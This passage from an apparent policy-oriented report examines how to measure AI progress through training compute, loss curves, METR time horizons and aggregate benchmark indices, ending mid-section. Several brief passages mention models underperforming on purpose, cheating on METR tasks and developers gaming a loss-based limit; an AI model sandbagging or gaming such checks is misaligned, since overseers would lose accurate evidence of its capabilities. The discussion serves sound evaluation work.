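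Epoch AI grades its confidence in its compute estimates and defines the grades by 90% intervals. If the interval for a model listed at 10²⁶ FLOP runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, it spans about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That ninefold range is as large as 16 months of growth at fivefold a year, so an assessment could not reliably tell which of two models released a year apart had used more compute.

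### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index gives a doubling time of about five months for notable models, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). That is about 5.3-fold growth a year. The two figures aren't independent, because the AI Index takes its compute data from Epoch.

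A growth rate can be more reliable than the estimates behind it, because random errors partly cancel across many models. Errors that all point the same way can still distort it. Suppose developers disclosed accurate figures for older models, but estimators overstate the newest models' compute by a factor of three. Over a four-year series, true growth of 3.8-fold a year would then look like fivefold.

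A disclosure in December 2026 suggests that this may be happening. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

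If training compute grew fivefold a year from the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it would reach about 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years later. Some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than about a ninth of that. The largest training runs may still be on the old trend, but the largest run no longer necessarily produces the most capable model. An assessment therefore has to decide whether its compute series follows the largest runs or the most capable models, and state the choice on the chart. It should also report the share of models in the series whose developers disclosed their compute, and mark figures as upper limits where the developer, like Anthropic, disclosed only a ceiling.

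### What chip-capacity series measure

Epoch AI also publishes estimates of the world's AI computing capacity, which are more up to date than any data on individual models. Computing capacity is easy to confuse with training compute, but they grow at different rates because they are measures of different things.

In October 2026, Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth has since shown signs of slowing further, but Stewart notes that these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

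Each year's sales add to the total capacity of the chips, which Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This average includes the surge of 2023. For the most recent year, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives 2.6-fold growth in total capacity. That is close to the growth rate of sales, as expected once sales have grown steadily for a while. If an assessment reported 3.3 one year and 2.6 the next, readers might infer a sudden slowdown, when most of the difference could come from the choice of period.

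Li's main estimate, from November 2026, is that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by using tools, and running them often depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory than on how fast it can do arithmetic. Newer chips have improved more at moving data than their raw arithmetic speed suggests. The figure therefore measures growth in how much AI work the world's chips could do if they all ran agents. This may be useful to a government interested in AI's effects on employment, but it doesn't measure how capable any model is.

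Compute spending grows at yet another rate. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that it grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A developer's compute budget also pays for experiments and serving customers, so it can quadruple without any single training run getting larger.

### Why the same compute buys more each year

The most serious objection to using compute as a stand-in for capability is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls.

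*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, uses more than 200 evaluations of how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 90% interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to annual improvements from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold.

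*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent estimate. It places models on one capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then separates the gains due to extra compute from those due to better software. Epoch AI summarises the result as follows: the training compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year, which is at the top of the two- to sixfold range in the February 2026 safety report. The calculation uses each model's training compute, so the estimation errors that affect the growth rate also affect this result.

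The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2024, at each end of the safety report's range.

| Year | Needs fall twofold a year | Needs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The table can also be read the other way. At the sixfold rate, a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 2027 would match a 2024 run that used 216 times as much compute. This adjusted quantity is called effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* follows Epoch in defining it as the increase in scale that would have produced the same performance without any innovation.

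Effective compute combines hardware and software in one number, but the software part is so uncertain that it obscures the hardware part. The rate of algorithmic progress probably also depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. If many real techniques behave like this, a rate measured at the frontier will overstate how quickly small developers can catch up, and the lower entries in the sixfold column are too low.

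### Compute after pre-training

The formula with the factor of 6 covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. A complete count has to include this practice, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token the model writes and up to six more for each token it learns from. Developers rarely publish how many practice tokens they used. A series that counts only pre-training will understate total compute by a growing amount as reinforcement learning grows.

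Models also use compute when they answer. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it replies, and it usually does better when the chain is longer. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first such model, it published charts of accuracy against compute that appeared to show steady improvement. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times as much compute as the one before. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute added ten percentage points, going from 40% to 70% would take a thousand times as much compute per answer.

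A model's training compute stays the same even if the cost of its answers varies a thousandfold. One model's capabilities can therefore vary widely under a single training-compute figure, depending on how much the user is willing to spend. Because the capacity to run agents is growing faster than raw chip capacity, more users will be able to afford the expensive end of that range.

### The case for reporting compute anyway

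Supporters of reporting compute can fairly reply that it is physical. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which a few companies make, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. An inspector with access to the records can count operations without testing the model, so memorised answers and deliberate underperformance cannot distort the count. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, whereas they can measure a benchmark score only once the model exists.

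Laws already use training compute to set thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ FLOP and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Governments that enforce such thresholds need to know how many models are above them, regardless of how well compute indicates capability.

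However, a threshold written in FLOP corresponds to a different level of capability each year. In the table, the compute needed to match the 2024 model falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or a little over three years at the twofold rate. Anthropic's disclosure is a more direct problem for California, because some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and so fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

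Compute is therefore worth reporting as an input, on its own chart, with disclosed and estimated values in different colours. It can help explain why capability rose, but it shouldn't be the evidence for whether capability rose.

### What perplexity measures

Text-prediction error gets closer to capability because it measures how well training worked. A language model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator then looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the loss is the average of the negative logarithms, and perplexity is the same quantity without the logarithm:

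loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the negative natural logarithm of 0.01 is 4.61, so the loss is 4.61 / 4 = 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.2. On average, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between three equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

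The score depends on the tokeniser, the software that splits the text into tokens. A second model's tokeniser might cut the same sentence into three longer tokens. If that model also gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.01, it predicts the text equally well, but its loss is 4.61 / 3 = 1.54 and its perplexity is 4.6. The second model looks much worse only because the evaluator divided by three instead of four.

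Dividing by the number of characters removes this problem. If the sentence has 20 characters, both models need 0.33 bits per character. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) used this unit to compare language models' text prediction with their average benchmark scores, and fitted a straight line to the results. Bits are the natural unit because the better a program predicts what comes next in a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text.

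A model's loss depends on the choice of text, and no change of units can correct for this. Computer code is more repetitive than poetry, so the same model will usually have a lower loss on code. The text also has to be new to the model, because contamination makes the loss misleadingly low, just as it inflates benchmark scores.

### OpenAI's proposal

Developers have used loss internally for years but rarely publish it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of its models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a good predictor on a huge amount of text, and that developers should therefore use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

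Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

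*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. It adds that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the losses use natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. It's hard to see from those numbers why the later model can do original mathematics when GPT-3.5 could barely do homework. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

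*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure while many benchmarks became obsolete. OpenAI's own loss curve gives reason to doubt this. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Models improved greatly while loss was flat, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In 2025, an assessment that relied on loss would have wrongly reported to governments that progress had nearly stopped.

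The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the figures weren't corrected, the switch would have hidden some real improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a little text that its models have never seen, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

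### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. As evidence, he set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. The Japanese news site oaoage tabulated the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

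| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on capability, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. The pattern is similar but smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

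The index belongs to one of OpenAI's competitors, so it is not ideal evidence. But the public estimates by Ho, Denain and colleagues put OpenAI's four models in the same order, with o3 at 2.51, o1 at 2.28, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-4o at 1.77.

Kaplan also objects that developers under a limit could change their training methods so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. He expects they would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents in which models behaved in ways nobody intended.

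These last objections matter less for an assessment that only tracks progress, as long as nobody attaches a limit to the number. A limit gives developers a reason to make their models look worse, and values from before and after it may not be comparable. Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning applies with or without a limit. Ivanov estimates the size of that effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which studies reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web text. It may not hold for closed models, but it suggests that around half of recent progress does not show up in loss.

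### Publishing a loss series

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 come from internal code that it kept out of training, and Anthropic uses its own codebase. A loss of 0.80 at one company therefore can't be compared with a loss of 0.80 at the other. oaoage reports that Kaplan considers only the slopes of the curves comparable. But the slopes also depend on the text, so even they aren't fully comparable. If one company's code is so repetitive that even weak models predict most of it, there is less left to improve, and the same advance will produce a smaller drop in loss.

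Until developers use the same test text, an assessment should plot each company's losses in a separate panel and compare a company only with its own past. The curves also cover unreleased models, which public benchmarks usually can't. OpenAI's includes an internal model from November 2026. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's includes internal models from August, September and November, and the November one has a sharply lower loss and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The assessment should mark the unreleased models clearly, because a series that mixes them with released ones will appear to jump whenever a company discloses more.

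To produce a comparable series, an independent body would need to hold a private collection of recent text, run each developer's pre-trained models on it, and report bits per character. Any competent group could start now with open-weight models. For closed models, the body would need access inside the companies, and developers seldom let outsiders use the pre-trained versions. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post proposes placing outside evaluators in the labs, while neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks.

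## Reporting the length of tasks AI can complete

The time horizon is easier to interpret than loss because its unit is hours of human work. It should also stay useful longer than a percentage score, since tasks have no maximum length. But somebody has to write the longer tasks and pay people to work through them, and in 2026 the best models' time horizons reached the length of METR's longest tasks.

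### How METR measures a time horizon

The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has five steps.

1. METR chooses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. Each task stands on its own, and a program scores the result as a pass or a fail.
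2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task length is two hours.
3. METR connects the model to software tools and runs it six to eight times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores.
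4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. Similar tasks form a family, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as four.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

To get a 95% confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, then takes the middle 95% of the results.

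The curve has this equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and k is the slope, which sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles.

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than 120 minutes. That is a factor of about five, which makes it 24 minutes. The same equation gives the chance of success at other lengths:

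| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

GPT-5 had a similar curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The units of the slope matter when recomputing such figures, because METR's formula uses natural logarithms, in which a slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes 0.87. Using 0.6 without converting it gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes.

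METR reads both horizons off one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements. If a model gets better at very long tasks and nothing else changes, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can go down. An assessment that charts only the 80% horizon, as the safety report did in February 2026, could therefore show a decline for a model that had improved.

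### What a two-hour horizon means

The two-hour figure is the time a person would need to complete the task. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the figure does not measure how long a model can work unattended.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is also an average, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who retries a failed task will therefore often get another failure.

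METR times people who know their field but have never seen the project before, and compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who knows the code would often finish sooner, so a two-hour task on METR's scale may take that employee much less than two hours. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

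Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing screenshots of METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. The horizon alone can't support that conclusion. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Extending the example curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 36 seconds, but that figure is not reliable enough to publish. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

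### The readings and their upper limit

The table gives METR's readings for four models. The reading for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Kwa's note, and the reading for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The figures for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The reading for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information.

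| Model | METR added it | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | – | New suite |

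The interval for Opus 4.5 extends past 20 hours, above the central estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because the models attempt the same tasks, and the same ones tend to be hard for all of them. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the 1.1 suite as nearly saturated. Three months later, METR measured Mythos Preview and added a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, so solving one more of them raises a model's success rate on those five by 20 percentage points.

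With so few long tasks, results on short tasks can change the estimate for long ones. Alexander Barry showed this for METR in March 2026 by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few careless failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. Once Barry removed those failures, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

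An assessment should therefore publish an estimate near the upper limit of the task suite as a lower bound. For Mythos Preview, the most defensible way to chart this is an upward arrow starting at 8.5 hours, the bottom of the interval. The chart's title should also include the words "best measured model", because METR doesn't test every release. In May 2026, its list of recent models without an estimate included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3.

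The UN panel's July chart more likely shows 80% horizons than 50% horizons, unless it leaves out the 2026 models. Its axis stops at four hours, and these readings put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon far above that.

METR replaced the suite on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results for public models. A journalist rounded the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra, so an assessment should get the exact value and its interval from METR before publishing it. The assessment should also start a new line on the chart for Astra, because METR tested it on different tasks from Mythos Preview.

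### How much the modelling choices matter

Barry also estimated how much recent results would have changed if METR had made other reasonable choices. The work followed a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

| Choice or source of error | Effect on recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | 50% horizon up to 35% lower, 80% horizon up to 100% higher |
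| Using only the private tasks (about 85% of the suite) | 50% horizon usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the task lengths | 50% horizon perhaps 30% lower, 80% horizon perhaps 20% higher, both very uncertain |
| Capping every task at eight hours | 50% horizon 10–15% lower |

The published intervals account only for the choice of tasks. Barry found that the alternatives mostly fall inside those intervals, which is reassuring but partly reflects how wide the intervals are. Most of the alternatives also lower the 50% horizon, so on statistical grounds the readings for early 2026 are more likely to be too high than too low.

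The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 solved one of these tasks in every run, while Opus 4.5 never solved it. The drop could indicate contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

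Barry tested how well each version of the curve predicted results on a family of tasks left out of the fit. The best predictor was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours instead of 12. For an assessment that reports one number from the 1.1 suite, the shared-slope estimate is better supported than the one on METR's chart.

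### Whether human time measures difficulty

The method assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how difficulty depends on human time, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

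The line was nearly straight overall but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, which means a 30-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction matters most for models from around GPT-4's time, and some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. It makes little difference for the strongest models.

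Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the current relationship between task length and difficulty should hold for longer tasks. If tasks of 40 to 200 hours are all about equally hard, for example, a small improvement in a model could raise its time horizon fivefold. They recommend publishing a second chart beside the horizon, showing each model's chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, such as one hour, four hours and 16 hours. On that chart, the lines for task lengths of similar difficulty would bunch together.

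They also found that running a model more times on the same task adds little information. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Adding tasks would narrow the intervals much more than adding runs.

The human times have errors. METR counts only successful attempts, so if two people finish a task in three and five hours and a third gives up after eight, it records 3.9 hours, although the third attempt suggests that the task is longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the failed attempts included, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. Kwa replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Leaving out failures makes the horizons too short, while timing people who are new to the project makes them too long, and nobody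 knows how closely the two errors cancel out.

Individual timings are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timing and uses an expert's estimate instead, and 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four. Cotra notes that the longest tasks more often depend on estimates. Their lengths are also likely to be overestimated, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be those with upward errors.

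METR's general defence is that the growth rate matters more than any single measurement. If every task length is twice the true value, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. The task lengths also span a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors have little effect on the growth rate. ErnestScribbler's results support this. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

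The defence is weaker for an annual report, which compares two recent points near the top of the suite. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in a year, which is four doublings, or one every three months. If the 16-hour tasks really take eight hours, there were only three doublings, or one every four months. Kwa reports that a colleague at METR, Tom Cunningham, raised this concern about the estimates for long tasks. ErnestScribbler raises another version of it, which cannot be checked with the public data, that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them faster.

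### From test tasks to real work

Time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some domains, how long a task takes humans barely predicts whether a model succeeds. METR found this for video understanding, and Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An assessment should therefore always write "software time horizon" and never present the number as a measure of AI in general.

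Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions, are graded automatically and don't involve consulting colleagues. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test grades it. Kwa gives a reason to expect this gap to persist. Developers can use any task that can be graded automatically for reinforcement learning, so models get the most practice on the work that is easiest to test.

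The November suite includes some work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on tasks its own staff do, as none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

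In OpenAI's data on its own researchers, agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If success falls with task length at close to the usual rate, a rough estimate of the 50% horizon for this work is a little over two hours, and a work week is nearly 20 times as long.

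*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap at 80% success. For the same models, METR-style extrapolation predicts horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, these predictions come from converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into hours, not from METR measurements, so an error in the conversion would appear as a gap between tests and reality. People also delegate vague or impossible tasks, which METR removes from its suite, and a few of those can keep a model below 80% at almost any length. The twentyfold gap at 50% success is less sensitive to such tasks and is therefore the better guide, though it compares different tasks and perhaps different models.

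Despite a gap of that size, the horizon can still be useful for tracking change, but an assessment can't use it to tell a government that AI now does a week of a researcher's work.

### Ways to extend the range

METR's November update extended the range by adding longer tasks. This approach disrupts continuity the least because the unit stays the same. But the new tasks still have to resemble the old ones, and METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even its previous, smaller expansion had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

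Cost is the larger obstacle. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, and so does the cost of timing people on the same number of frontier tasks. A suite whose longest tasks are four times the best model's horizon would last about seven months, less than the year between annual reports.

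Very long tasks are also hard to define. People who spend months on a project usually work with others and get feedback along the way, whereas METR's earlier suites had no tasks in which the model interacts with a person. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual guidance or with none, which the method does not establish.

Using a language model to estimate how long tasks take people could cut the cost and still give results in hours. The estimates would need checking against real timings, though, and the longest tasks in the 1.1 suite take no more than 30 hours, so the suite can't be used to check estimates for longer tasks. Whoever runs the series would also have to keep using the same version of the model, because the scale would shift each time they replaced it with a better one.

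A more reliable shortcut is to infer difficulty from the results, since a task that only the strongest models solve is probably harder than one that most models solve. Nguyen and Fithian did this with item response theory, a statistical method that testing agencies use to put pupils and exam questions on one scale. After rescaling, their ability scores matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. An assessment could therefore use ability scores to continue the curve when human timings are no longer available. This would need no new human work beyond writing the tasks, but the new points would not be measurements in hours.

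Observational data come from real use, so they avoid the problem of tidy tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much its researchers use agents, how they spend their time and how many experiments they run. These data are easy to collect because the company already has the logs, but they need their own series. Success rates in that series can stay at 46% while capability rises, because people give agents harder work as the agents improve. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a human, as OpenAI does, removes part of this effect. An assessment also has to trust the company's records, because outsiders cannot repeat the measurements.

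Governments often most want to know how much faster people work with AI. The horizon doesn't directly measure this. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, and a researcher gives it a four-hour task. Writing the instructions and checking the result takes one hour. Half the time the agent fails and the researcher does the task by hand, so the work takes three hours on average, a speed-up of 1.33. If instructing and checking takes more than two hours, the agent slows the researcher down on average.

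Measuring the speed-up properly requires randomised trials or detailed records of how people work, and above all access. METR got unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it. An assessment can report the speed-up figure beside the time horizon, but can't use it to extend the time-horizon series. The figure covers one company in one month, so it can't show a trend until METR can repeat the study under the same terms.

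## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Any single benchmark eventually saturates, and in 2026 even METR's longest tasks became too easy for the best models. An aggregate index combines many tests, so harder ones can replace easier ones that are no longer useful. But hardly any model has been run on all the tests, because few people would pay to run a 2023 model on research mathematics it is sure to fail, or a 2026 model on primary-school word problems.

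### How models that never took the same test can share a scale

Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks, and only model B has taken both:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | – | 73% |

We can compare A with C by converting each score p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). This turns 50% into 0, 88% into 2, 27% into −1 and 73% into 1. We assume that ten more points of capability raise the log-odds by 1 on both tests. B beats A by 2 on the easy test, so B is 20 points above A. C beats B by 2 on the hard test, so C is 20 points above B. If A is at 100, B is at 120 and C is at 140.

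The tests go on the same scale as the models. A benchmark's difficulty is defined as the capability at which a model scores 50%, which puts the easy test at 100 and the hard one at 130. The missing scores can then be predicted. C should get about 98% on the easy test, and A about 5% on the hard one.

B is the weak point because it is the only connection between the tests. If some answers to the easy test had leaked and raised B's score from 88% to 95%, B's estimate would be about 129 and C's about 149. C's estimate would rise by nine points even though C never took the leaked test. A real index needs many models connecting each pair of tests, so that one bad score can't shift the other estimates this much.

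Item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data, is used to compare pupils who sit different exam papers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adapts it to compare AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

### The formula behind the ECI

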